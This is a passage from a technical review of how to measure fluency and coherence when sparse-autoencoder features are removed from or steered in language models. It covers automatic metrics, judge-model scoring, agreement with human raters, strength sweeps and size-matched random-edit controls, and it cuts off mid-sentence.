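Macocco and colleagues give examples. Told to narrate a conflict, one model wrote about how people play a sport on roller blades, which scored 0.04. Told to describe a sound, another gave a long definition of sound and scored 0.66. Across their experiments, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a judge model's ratings of how well the text followed the instruction. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put everything in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.)

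A reply can be close in topic to the prompt without doing what the prompt asks, though. "I don't have secrets to share" scores well as a reply to "Tell a secret" because it repeats the request, but a good answer to "Share an observation" need not mention sharing or observing. Such a refusal would be a bad result if the removal was supposed to leave ordinary requests unaffected. The score also depends little on whether the sentences follow from each other, as long as they stay on the subject.

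Similarity between outputs shows whether the model has begun to write the same thing regardless of the prompt. It is the average over all pairs of texts:

$$\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(E(y_i),E(y_j)\big)$$

In the carrot examples, two texts about carrots had a similarity of 0.47, while the London and rabbit texts had −0.06. A high average similarity between answers can mean that they have all collapsed into the same few phrases, or that the prompts were alike, so it is only informative when compared with the average for unedited answers to the same prompts. A low average is weak evidence of quality, because different kinds of nonsense are also dissimilar.

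Two alternatives need no embedding model. Self-BLEU measures how much each text's wording overlaps with that of the others. The compression ratio is the size of a file containing all the outputs divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, and it rises with repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that the compression ratio contains most of the information in the slower n-gram measures and recommends reporting both, along with the length of the texts.

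The parts of speech can show a change of style that these measures miss. If $P_0(k)$ is the share of words in category $k$ in the unedited text and $P_1(k)$ the share in the edited text, the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_k P_0(k)\log\frac{P_0(k)}{P_1(k)}$$

Suppose 25 per cent of the words are nouns, 20 per cent are verbs and 55 per cent are anything else. If an edit changes these shares to 50, 10 and 40 per cent, $D$ is 0.14. The model may have started repeating a noun or writing in lists, so someone has to read examples to find out which. If an edit only shuffled the words and each word kept its tag, the shares wouldn't change and $D$ would be zero. A measure based on compressing the sequence of tags does take order into account. Of the measures compared in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, this one showed the most differences between summaries by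 models and texts by people.

MAUVE compares a set of outputs with a set of human texts, using embeddings from another model. It is the only measure here with evidence that it tracks whether text makes sense, but the result depends on the embedding model. With the default, GPT-2, ten random tokens at the start of each text lowered the score by only 1.3 per cent, while the same error at the end lowered it by 99.4 per cent. According to He et al., this is because GPT-2's final vector mostly reflects the most recent text. With a different model, ELECTRA, MAUVE reacted to errors in every position and to swapped sentences. MAUVE's ranking of eight GPT-2 configurations and human text had a correlation of 0.98 with people's ratings of how sensible the text was. MAUVE needs human text of the same kind as the outputs, which is easy to find for encyclopedia articles but much harder to find for a chatbot's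 answers about itself.

### How well the cheap measures match judged fluency

The most thorough comparison of these measures on deliberately altered models comes from Macocco and colleagues. They used four language models, Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. They compared five ways of changing what the models write about:

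- **Prompting** puts an instruction such as "You are an expert of X" before the request.
- **Fine-tuning** trains a small set of added weights on 400 sentences about the concept.
- **ITI** adds a direction learned by a classifier that separates text with the concept from text without it.
- **CAA** adds the average difference between the activations on those two kinds of text.
- **Linear AcT** learns a linear map that moves one set of activations towards the other.

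With the unaltered model as a sixth condition, this gives 48 combinations. In the main experiment, they made the models write about each of 60 concepts, from carrots to gymnastics, in response to general requests such as "Tell a story". They generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each concept and combination. A larger model, OLMo2-32B, rated the fluency of each text from 0 to 2, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with people's. They then averaged each measure within each combination and correlated the 48 averages.

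Perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with judged fluency, while the type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81. The steering methods often made base models repeat the concept, which lowered both perplexity and fluency. Fine-tuning tended to produce ornate sentences with high perplexity and high fluency ratings. Broken text usually has high perplexity, but these two patterns cancelled out that relationship over the 48 combinations.

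The comparison therefore mixes very different models and methods. Perplexity may work better when a researcher avoids much of this mixing by removing one feature from one model and comparing texts of the same length on the same prompts, but a single correlation over all the combinations can't show that. The correlation also can't show how well the type-token ratio identifies individual bad texts, because averaging over thousands of texts removes most of the noise.

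The rating instructions probably also contributed to the 0.81. The judge was told to give a 0 to text that was, for example, "incomprehensible or repetitive", and to ignore coherence with any wider context. A measure of repetition should agree well with ratings based on that definition of fluency, and we can learn little about coherence from the result. The instruction-tuned models were also hard to steer and nearly all scored close to 2, so much of the variation in fluency came from the base models.

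None of the five methods uses an SAE, and the fluency correlations come from adding a concept, so applying them to feature removal is an inference. This inference is reasonable for strong subtractions, which can also cause repetition, but weaker for zero ablation, which changes the vector less and may cause subtler damage. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the type-token ratio would remain sensitive enough for methods whose effects go beyond repetition.

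They also checked two measures of the concept that take little compute. The embedding similarity between the concept's name and the text correlated at 0.97 with the judge's rating of whether the concept was present. In a separate experiment on reducing toxicity, the share of texts that a small classifier labelled harmless correlated at 0.96 with the judge's rating. This supports using a classifier to measure suppression across many settings, at least for toxicity. Neither measure tests quality. The text that repeats "carrots are carrot" had a higher concept similarity (0.60) than the sensible description of carrots (0.54).

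### An audit of the standard detectors

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the loop and length rules on text from SAE steering. For each setting, they calculated a diversity ratio, which is the average type-token ratio of the answers divided by the average for unedited answers to the same prompts. A ratio of 1 means the vocabulary is as varied as in the unedited answers. The table shows some of the settings, and "flagged" is the share of answers that broke at least one of the three rules.

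| Model and edit | Flagged | Diversity ratio | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it, one feature subtracted at 200 | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, same feature subtracted at 400 | 13.9% | 0.36 | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, disclaimer feature subtracted at 500 | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, disclaimer feature subtracted at 1,000 | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three features subtracted at 500 each | 4.2% | 0.56 | 11.1% |
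| Qwen3-1.7B, disclaimer feature strengthened at 500 | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, three features strengthened at 500 each | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |

In the last row, the detector flagged no broken text, although the vocabulary was about a third as varied as normal and no answer was intact. That setting strengthened features, as did the other one where the detector completely missed a large loss of diversity. The detector flagged text a little more often when features were subtracted, but it still missed most of the damage. For Gemma at the higher strength, it flagged about one answer in seven, although none was intact. A low rate of loops is therefore, on its own, very little evidence that a model still writes well.

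The diversity ratio can also fail in the opposite direction. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three features from Qwen that were unrelated to the philosophical vocabulary, the detector flagged 54.2 per cent of the answers, but the diversity ratio was 1.17, higher than for normal text. One possible reason is that the ratio compares answers to the same prompts without correcting for their length, and a three-word answer will usually have a type-token ratio of 1.

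The intact share needs the same caution. Strengthening a single feature in Qwen left only 15.6 per cent of the model's recipes and instructions intact by this test, but the diversity ratio was 0.92, so many of the texts that failed were probably just lists. The threshold of 0.60 and the five-word rule came from looking at examples, and nobody has calibrated them against human ratings.

Combining measures, as He and colleagues also advise, makes these failures fairly easy to catch. Counting repeated sequences identifies text whose perplexity is low because it loops. Perplexity helps detect incoherent text that has a normal type-token ratio, and tracking length shows whether these measures changed because the answers got shorter. Each measure should be compared with its value for the unedited model on the same prompts. Even together, these measures are weak at detecting whether sentences follow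 from each other.

### Why benchmark scores are no substitute

Many papers on steering report accuracy on a capability benchmark, such as MMLU, as evidence that an edit did no general harm. Goyal and colleagues measured both benchmark accuracy and fluency. At the highest strength, GPT-2 Small wrote almost nothing coherent, but its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks barely changed. The largest drop was about 6 per cent, on a set of yes-or-no questions.

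The two results are compatible because such benchmarks, like the multiple-choice tests of knowledge, usually only compare the probabilities of given answers. Suppose the question is where fish live, and the model gives "in water" a probability of 0.2 and "in trees" 0.001. After an edit, these fall to 0.0002 and 0.00001. The model is still marked correct, because the right answer is 20 times as probable as the wrong one. But if it had to write the answer itself, it would almost certainly write something else. The model also makes only one choice, after a clean, human-written question, so errors cannot build up over a text.

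Goyal and colleagues take the stable accuracy to mean that the model kept its knowledge and mainly had trouble choosing replacement words. That is plausible, but GPT-2 Small is a weak model and may be close to guessing on some of these tasks, which would leave its accuracy little room to fall. Benchmarks are still worth running to check whether a removal has damaged unrelated knowledge, but testing whether the model can still write requires generated text.

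## Rating the text with judge models and people

Counting words and phrases can't show whether a text makes sense, so most studies of steering also have a judge model score the output. This is cheap (Goyal and colleagues spent about $25 on their fluency ratings), but the scores are only useful if people reading the same texts would broadly agree with them.

### The AxBench ratings

The usual set-up comes from AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AXBENCH* to compare SAEs with other ways of steering a model. A judge gives each text separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how well it follows the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The harmonic mean then combines them, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* sets out:

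$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so frequent mentions of the concept can't make up for garbled text. In that paper's version, the model answers ten instructions at each of six steering strengths, with up to 128 tokens per answer. Five of the instructions are used to choose the best strength and the other five to score it.

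AxBench tests how well a method adds a concept. Simple baselines beat SAEs on it, although Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought SAEs close to the level of fine-tuning by using a supervised method to choose and label features. Neither result shows how well SAEs remove a concept. For removal, the concept scale also has to be reversed, so that text without the concept scores highest. Macocco and colleagues did this for toxicity, giving 2 for no toxic content, 1 for hints of it and 0 for explicit toxicity.

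Goyal and colleagues adapted the fluency prompt from AxBench. It gives the judge the opening of a sentence and the model's continuation, and asks for a rating of the continuation alone. The judge should ignore relevance, informativeness and coherence with any wider context. It first describes any unnatural phrasing, awkward transitions, grammatical errors or repetition, and then gives a score:

- 0 for text that is highly unnatural, for example incomprehensible or repetitive;
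- 1 for text that is somewhat fluent but has noticeable errors or awkward phrasing;
- 2 for text that is fluent and almost perfect.

In an invented example, a researcher has removed profanity from a model and asks it to write a complaint to a bus company. A judge that follows the instructions closely would probably give these scores:

| Text | No profanity | Instruction | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
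| The number 9 left early again on Monday and I missed a hospital appointment. Buses are red so that hospitals can leave early. | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| The number 9 is leaving early again at Monday and I missed appointment of hospital. Please you tell to the drivers. | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The bus company could act on the lower-scoring complaint, while the higher-scoring one ends in nonsense. A strict judge might take a point off for the awkward transition, but none of the ratings covers whether the sentences fit together, so measuring coherence requires an additional rating.

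Coherence ratings need a definition of coherence, because studies use the word differently. *Mind the coherence gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, used a judge that rated coherence from 1 to 5. Its scale covered both logical consistency and fluency, so a low score could mean a problem with either. Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small wrote almost entirely incoherent text, but their prompt excludes coherence with the wider context, so the finding is about fluency.

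### What a three-point scale hides

Correct prose gets a 2 whether it is plain or excellent, so the score stays at 2 if removing a feature makes the writing duller without introducing errors. A text that repeats one phrase and a text of random words both get 0, although they may need different fixes.

An average score doesn't show how much quality varies between texts. A mean of 1 could come from 100 slightly awkward texts or from 50 perfect texts and 50 unreadable ones, and most users would much prefer the first set. Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the share of texts at each score.

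Combining fluency with other measures can make a damaged model look improved. Ashuach and colleagues took the harmonic mean of five numbers, each expressed on a scale from 0 to 100: fluency, the concept score, two measures of retained knowledge, and the share of hazardous questions the model got wrong. After their method removed hazardous biology from Llama-3.1-8B, fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2, but the combined score rose from 56.6 to 60.1 because the increase in wrong answers to hazardous questions outweighed the loss of fluency.

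In the same experiments, the unmodified models scored only between 1.05 and 1.27 for fluency, out of a maximum of 2. An edited model's score therefore needs to be compared with the unmodified model's score. An edited model that scores 1.0 may have lost almost no fluency, even though its score is half the maximum.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses a more detailed scheme. Its judge rates each text from 0 to 4 on the concept and on the original task, and separately flags texts that have collapsed into loops or broken formatting. For each prompt, the judge is given three unlabeled texts in shuffled order: one unedited, one steered with the SAE feature, and one steered with an equally large push in a random direction. The random push is a particularly useful control for removal experiments. If it damages the text as much as removing the feature does, the damage probably comes from the size of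 the edit, and choosing a better feature may not help.

### Agreement between runs of the same judge

A judge model can give the same text different scores on different runs. Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the same 250 texts three times, and the scores varied even with greedy decoding. Raw agreement was 87.6 per cent. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.77.

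All 250 texts came from one setting, Gemma-2-2B with a single feature set to zero, so the result may not apply to the much worse text from GPT-2 Small. Judges could be more consistent there, since there is little doubt about the quality of plainly broken text.

This random variation mostly averages out over hundreds of texts, and scoring each text twice, as *SAEScientist-Bench* does, reduces it further. Researchers also compare judges with people because averaging doesn't remove consistent errors. For example, a judge that gave every text a 2 would match its own scores perfectly, but those scores would be useless.

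### Agreement between judges and people

Macocco and colleagues made the most relevant comparison of human fluency ratings with those of a judge model, OLMo2-32B. They randomly sampled 1,200 texts from their experiments on adding concepts, divided them among themselves, and scored them using the judge's instructions, without knowing which model or method had produced each text. They also scored 200 texts from the toxicity experiment.

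They report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much better two raters agree than they would by chance, given how often each uses each score. They weight it so that a two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference. The percentages here come from their published counts, which cover 1,188 of the 1,200 texts.

| Rating | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Weighted kappa |
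|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept added | 83.5% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 0.78 |
| Instruction following | 68.8% | 27.4% | 3.8% | 0.46 |
| Fluency | 84.5% | 14.2% | 1.3% | 0.62 |
| Toxicity removed | 86.0% | 14.0% | 0% | 0.86 |

The judge matched people almost as often on fluency as on toxicity, yet the kappas are far apart. The formula explains why:

$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

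$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average distance between the two scores for a text, and $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average distance expected if the judge's scores were shuffled among the texts. The observed distances are similar, at 0.17 for fluency and 0.14 for toxicity, but the kappas imply chance distances of about 0.44 and 0.97. The fluency scores must therefore have been bunched together, while the toxicity scores were spread towards the two ends of the scale. If the fluency scores had been as spread out as the toxicity scores, the same observed distance would have given a kappa of about 0.83.

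The lower figure may still be a problem. When most texts are fluent, a judge can match people most of the time by nearly always answering 2. A removal experiment needs a judge that recognises the texts people score 0 or 1, and the published counts don't show how often it does. *Frankentext* (2025), which had people rate stories stitched together from fragments, also reports high raw agreement but low kappa-type scores when most texts got the same label. It is best to publish the full table of human scores against judge scores along with the kappa.

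The low agreement on instruction following is largely due to 176 cases in which the person gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Many of these texts defined the thing mentioned in the prompt instead of doing what the prompt asked. For example, a model told to "Explain a belief" explained what a belief is. Macocco and colleagues say that accounting for this mismatch brings agreement close to that for the other ratings. But if removing a feature made a model give definitions instead of answers, this judge would probably miss it.

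The 0.62 for fluency has several limitations. The raters were the authors, who knew what the study was about but couldn't see where each text came from. Each scored a different set of texts, plus 30 that they all scored. Their agreement on those 30 was 0.82, averaged over pairs of raters and all the ratings, so it doesn't show how well they agreed on fluency alone. The texts also came from adding concepts without an SAE, rather than from removing SAE features.

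### Other checks and known biases

Most other comparisons of judges with people concern whether steering worked. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), a judge and the majority of three reviewers chose which of two texts showed more of a concept, and their kappa was also 0.62. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found much higher agreement, 0.93, between people and a panel of three judges who rated behaviours from 0 to 10. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.62 for fluency, because it comes from a longer scale and uses a weighting in which a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one.

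*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to sort steered texts into understeered, successfully steered and oversteered. GPT-5-nano's labels had a kappa of 0.83 with people's labels for 600 texts, and 0.74 with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.5. A judge's agreement with a stronger model can therefore differ from its agreement with people.

Long texts may be harder to judge. When *Frankentext* compared pairs of stories, the correlation between a judge model and people was about 0.41 for plot and for creativity, and 0.22 for how well the story developed. People agreed with one another more than with the judge. So good agreement on 100-token continuations is weak evidence that a judge can detect when a page of text gradually becomes less coherent.

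Judges can also be lenient. The judge used by Macocco and colleagues gave 72 per cent of texts the top score for instruction following, which left little room to distinguish between methods. In the toxicity experiment, the judge often refused to score instruction following because of its safety training. Such refusals can distort the baseline in particular, because the unedited model writes more offensive text.

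The order in which the judge gives its score and explanation also matters. AxBench asks for the explanation first, but Macocco and colleagues found that OLMo2-32B agreed better with people when it gave the score first. This also cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10. Another judge might behave differently, so it is worth testing both orders against human ratings if they are available.

### Choosing texts and raters for a human study

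Suppose a researcher sets a model's profanity features to zero and wants to know whether its ordinary writing has suffered. The researcher needs answers to the same prompts from the edited and unmodified models, and ideally from a model with a random edit of the same size. Many of the prompts should be unrelated to profanity. If only one model swears, raters can guess which model wrote which answer, and some will mark the swearing down even when asked about grammar.

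Raters should see all the texts, including those from a baseline, mixed together in random order. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, a 2020 paper on turning data into sentences, asked crowd workers to rate machine-written and human-written sentences together. Its own system scored higher for fluency than the human text on three of four datasets. Since even human writing doesn't always get full marks, an edited model's score means little without a baseline to compare it with.

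Raters shouldn't know which model wrote each text. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which compared a targeted ablation of the model Minerva-7B with a random one, the outside rater's form left out the condition's name, which is safer than asking raters to ignore it. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) hired raters through a freelance marketplace and told them neither the hypotheses nor the conditions. The raters also had to confirm in writing that they hadn't used AI tools. This matters when the ratings are used to check a judge model, because if a rater pastes the texts into a chatbot, the check only compares one model with another.

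### Asking about fluency and coherence

A rater who is annoyed by bad grammar may also give a low score for coherence. To avoid this, *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) had 20 people rate each batch of texts for fluency and another 20 rate it for coherence. Even then, errors of meaning can affect fluency ratings. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* suggests this may have happened with the phrase "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif", which is grammatical but names a person where a length should be.

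The instructions for raters have to cover awkward cases. Generated texts often stop at a length limit, so *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* told raters not to treat an incomplete final word or sentence as a mistake. It also told them to treat simple English as equal to complex English. To rate coherence, raters also need to see the prompt so they can tell whether the answer keeps to it.

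People seem to agree less about coherence than about fluency. When two people rated each line of rap lyrics in *Evaluating Creative Language Generation* (2016), their raw agreement was 0.67 for fluency and 0.43 for coherence. Rap is an extreme case, because a line can change the subject on purpose, but a study of coherence should probably use more raters per text than a study of fluency.

### Scales or paired comparisons

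In a paired comparison, the rater sees the edited and unmodified models' answers to the same prompt side by side and chooses the better one or calls a tie. This can reveal differences too small to change a score on a three-point scale, but it can't show how good either answer is. If both models write badly, the result may still be an even split. Scales measure the level of quality, so a study that has the resources for both methods should use both.

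The study design has to keep raters' habits, such as picking the first text, from being mistaken for preferences. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* randomized the order of the two texts and which end of the concept reviewers had to look for. *Style Over Substance* (2023) made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before answering so that they had time to read both texts.

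The number of pairs determines how small a difference the study can detect. If people have no preference and there are no ties, the edited text will win between about 40 and 60 per cent of the time in most studies of 100 pairs. With 400 pairs, the range is about 45 to 55 per cent. Having more people rate the same pairs makes the result for each pair more reliable, but it isn't a substitute for adding new pairs, because all the ratings of one pair depend on the same two texts.

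### Several raters and their agreement

If only one person rates each text, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a bad text or a harsh rater. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* used the majority of three reviews. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, two volunteers who had not taken part in the experiments scored 180 texts and marked the passage that justified each score. Their scores were within one point for 82 per cent of the texts. For the 17 texts where they differed by three points or more, an author decided the score without seeing which condition the text came from.

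Researchers should report how often raters agreed before they settled their disagreements, and should expect agreement to fall as the scale gets finer. The two people who labelled the results of the ablations in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* agreed on 84 per cent of cases with two categories and 68 per cent with five. In an earlier round, when a language model took the place of one of them, the kappa was higher with two categories (0.76, compared with 0.68 for the two people) but lower with five (0.42, compared with 0.54). A judge model that seems as good as a person on a coarse question may therefore not be as good on a detailed one.

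### Human ratings of text from SAE edits

A limited search found no study in which independent people rated the fluency or coherence of text that a model wrote after SAE features were removed. The closest studies each meet only some of these conditions.

*Through the LENS* (2026) has the most suitable human ratings. Forty people rated 80 texts for concept and fluency on the AxBench scale, with ten ratings per text. The texts came from four methods, one of which used an SAE and produced only 20 of them. But the methods added concepts rather than removing them, and the models process images as well as text.

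In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) strengthened and suppressed SAE features in Gemma-3-4B-IT to study how the model represents the character it is playing. They checked a judge model's account of what each feature does against human annotations, but this account covered the effect of the edit, not the quality of the writing. In *SAEExplainer*, people judged feature labels and saw no edited text. Using the labels, they picked out the text that activated the feature in about 44 of 50 cases.

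The evidence on how SAE removal affects writing comes mostly from judge models and automatic measures. For example, Goyal and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B wrote about as well as before when they steered it away from toxicity. They checked that GPT-4o mini's judgments were consistent with each other but report no human ratings of fluency. Collecting human ratings would be a fairly small task. If three people each rated 250 of Gemma's normal texts and 250 from the highest steering strength, they would give 1,500 ratings in total, each for a text of about one sentence.

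## Setting the strength and recognising damage

Subtracting a feature weakly may leave its concept in the text, and subtracting it strongly may badly damage the writing, so an experiment at a single strength can't show whether a bad result comes from the method or from the chosen strength. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) reports severe damage from steering features in two Llama models, but it used only the default strength of a commercial tool and acknowledges that another setting might have done less harm.

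### Running a sweep

A sweep repeats the same test at a series of strengths. The researcher keeps the prompts, the decoding rule and the length limit fixed, generates several texts per prompt at each strength, and measures both suppression and text quality. The series has to include zero, which leaves the model unedited and provides the baseline for every other setting.

Strengths are easier to compare between models as fractions of the residual vector's length. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, set them this way:

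$$\alpha=r\,\bar h$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average length of the residual vector on a sample of text, and the researcher varies $r$. The paper reports that steering often requires adding a vector about as long as the residual vector, or longer.

Zero ablation has no strength to vary, but a researcher can vary the number of features set to zero instead.

Each setting can be plotted as a point on a graph, with suppression on one axis and text quality on the other. Some settings are bad choices because another setting gives both more suppression and better text. The remaining points form the trade-off curve, which papers often call the Pareto frontier.

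It helps to draw separate curves for different kinds of prompt or target. When *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* steered models towards several types of question, the writing began to degrade at lower strengths for two of the types than for the others. This may be because the models rarely produce those two types unprompted and need stronger steering to do so.

### How the effect and the damage grow

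*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives mathematically how steering strength should affect a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, then tests the predictions on eleven real language models. Its steering direction is the difference between the average activations on text with and without a concept. It leaves SAE features to future work.

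For small strengths, they predict that the model's average loss rises by about

$$\Delta(\alpha)\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

Here $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs. For each possible next token, $M$ is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that the model might write next in context $j$. A direction that raised the scores of all those tokens equally would do no damage, because their probabilities would stay the same.

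The damage grows with the square of the strength because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss. A small push in either direction therefore raises the loss only slightly at first. If a strength of 10 raises the loss by 0.01, a strength of 20 should raise it by about 0.04.

As the strength increases, the probability of the concept changes slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. A good setting exists if the quick change happens before the damage gets large.

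At very high strengths the loss stops rising. The model's final normalization rescales the activation vector, so a large enough change makes everything else in it negligible, and the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt. A loss that levels off therefore does not mean the model has recovered.

The real models mostly behaved as predicted. On a million tokens of web text, the loss curve was U-shaped around zero and flat at the extremes. The S-shape appeared less reliably, because at some strengths punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the text degenerated.

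Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength in two steps. The researcher first finds the strength at which the text clearly breaks down and ignores everything beyond it. Within the remaining range, the researcher then picks the setting with the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a limit, such as a maximum rise in loss. For removal, that means the most suppression the limit allows. The researcher should set the limit before seeing the results, since it is easy to find a reason afterwards why the most impressive setting was acceptable.

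### Comparing methods along the whole curve

One method beats another along the whole curve if it suppresses the concept more at every level of text quality. Often the curves cross. In this invented example, each row shows the most suppression that a method achieves while keeping a given share of texts readable:

| Readable texts | Suppression with method A | Suppression with method B |
|---|---|---|
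| 95% | 40% | 20% |
| 85% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 70% | 95% |

A is the better choice for someone who needs at least 85 per cent of texts to be readable. But B would look better in a paper that multiplied the two numbers and reported each method's best result. B would score 0.57 against A's 0.51, at a setting where four in ten of B's texts are unreadable.

A minimum quality level, or gate, prevents this, but the choice of level affects the comparison. Xenos and colleagues reported each method's best AxBench score without a gate, then tested the effect of requiring both the fluency and instruction ratings to reach a minimum. A minimum of 1.0 out of 2 changed little. Above 1.2, scores fell sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest steering effects. At 1.7, no concept remained on which every method passed, so a strict gate can leave nothing to compare. A fixed gate can even exclude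 the unedited model, so it makes more sense to set the gate relative to that model's score.

Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 500 randomly chosen SAE features at a range of strengths, and a judge model rated how well the texts matched each feature's label and how fluent they were. They then repeated the sweep with an extra step after each edit. A second network, trained on a billion residual vectors, added noise to the edited vector and then removed the noise, which moves the vector back towards those the model normally produces. This step improved the trade-off curve between the two ratings, so that at similar fluency the text matched the feature's label better.

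Some of the damage from steering therefore comes from pushing the vector into a region the model does not normally use, and researchers can avoid part of this damage without losing the steering effect. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a similar improvement from building the correction into the language model, whose later layers can discard unusual parts of the vector. Both experiments added concepts. A correction that restores normal-looking vectors could also restore a removed concept, so it would need to be tested separately for suppression.

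### Choosing the strength on separate prompts

The best strength in a sweep, like the best layer, may score well partly by luck on the prompts used to find it. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) therefore distinguishes oracle scores, for which the strength is chosen on the test prompts, from fair scores, for which it is chosen on half of the prompts and evaluated on the other half.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature because they didn't expect one value to suit every feature. They tried strengths from 100 to 575 in steps of 25, with 20 answers at each. They then divided the answers into four parts, chose the strength using three, scored it on the fourth, and averaged over many splits. This method makes good use of a small number of texts and would work equally well for removal.

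### Sweeping the disclaimer feature

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's sweep of strengths on Qwen3-1.7B's disclaimer feature shows how abruptly text can break. At each strength, they generated 12 answers to each of eight questions about the model's nature, such as "Are you sentient?". They used constant subtraction, not zero ablation. An answer again counts as intact if it has no repeated five-word sequence and a varied vocabulary.

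| Amount subtracted | Answers with a disclaimer | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 of 96 (87.5%) | 89 of 96 (92.7%) |
| 500 | 70 of 96 (72.9%) | 86 of 96 (89.6%) |
| 1,000 | 3 of 96 (3.1%) | 28 of 96 (29.2%) |

Subtracting 500 removed a sixth of the disclaimers and did almost no damage to the text. Subtracting 1,000 removed nearly all of them but damaged most of the text. If any setting removes the disclaimers and keeps the answers readable, it is somewhere between 500 and 1,000, a range that was not tested. The obvious next step is a second sweep at 600, 700, 800 and 900.

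At a strength of 1,000, only three answers contained a disclaimer, so at least 25 of the 28 intact answers had none. Subtracting the feature therefore suppresses disclaimers even in intact text, but few usable answers remain at this strength.

The size of the edit is part of the explanation. Qwen's residual vectors average only about 840 in length over the tokens it writes, roughly half the average over the prompt, so subtracting 1,000 changes a typical vector in the answer by more than its own length. Zero ablation usually changes the vector less, so the sweep doesn't show how much damage zeroing the feature would do.

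How much a given strength suppresses disclaimers also depends on the questions. On eight other open-ended prompts, such as "What sits with you?", the disclaimer rate started lower, at 23 per cent, and subtracting 500 reduced it to 8 per cent. That is a relative fall of about two thirds, compared with one sixth on the earlier prompts. Disclaimers are probably hardest to suppress when Qwen is asked directly about its nature.

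Gemma-2-2B-it showed the same gap between the strength that kept answers intact and the strength that removed disclaimers. Subtracting 200 from its disclaimer feature left most answers intact, but most still had a disclaimer. Subtracting 400 reduced the share with a disclaimer to 2.8 per cent, but left no answers intact.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came closer to a clean removal. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted 10 from a feature related to AI capabilities, disclaimers fell from 38.3 per cent to zero, the loop detector flagged nothing, and vocabulary diversity stayed at 86 per cent of normal. But one answer contains the sentence "I am a very boring and simple a thing," a grammatical error that no measure of repetition would detect. Only 13.3 per cent of the Llama answers were intact, though half the prompts asked for practical instructions, which often repeat phrases anyway.

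### Removing three features at once

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the disclaimer feature from Qwen together with two others, which relate to the philosophy of mind and to wonder about the cosmos, at a strength of 500 each. This left some recipes with a layout but no real content, although none of the three features has any obvious connection with cooking. One recipe, for tomato soup, was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". Instructions for changing a tyre contained codes such as "(CCL)", and an explanation of a car engine repeated "high-pressure, and high-pressure".

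A detector written for this placeholder text flags any answer with at least two capitalized codes in brackets or one code of the "Vc. 100+" type. Of the seven answers it flagged, four were recipes, two were tyre instructions and one answered an open-ended question. It did not flag the engine explanations, which were broken in a different way.

The placeholder text has at least three possible causes: any change of that size to the model's activations, removing any three features that carry content, or removing these three in particular. Testing each one requires a different comparison.

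### Comparing edits of the same size

To test whether the size of the change alone causes the damage, the researcher pushes the vector the same distance in a random direction. This distance has to be the length of the whole change, not the strength applied to each feature. Subtracting three features at a strength of 500 each moves Qwen's vector by about 955, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared it with random pushes of 1,000.

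They checked the match with two numbers, the length of the edited vector divided by its original length, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a push of length $p$ at right angles to a vector of length $h$, these are

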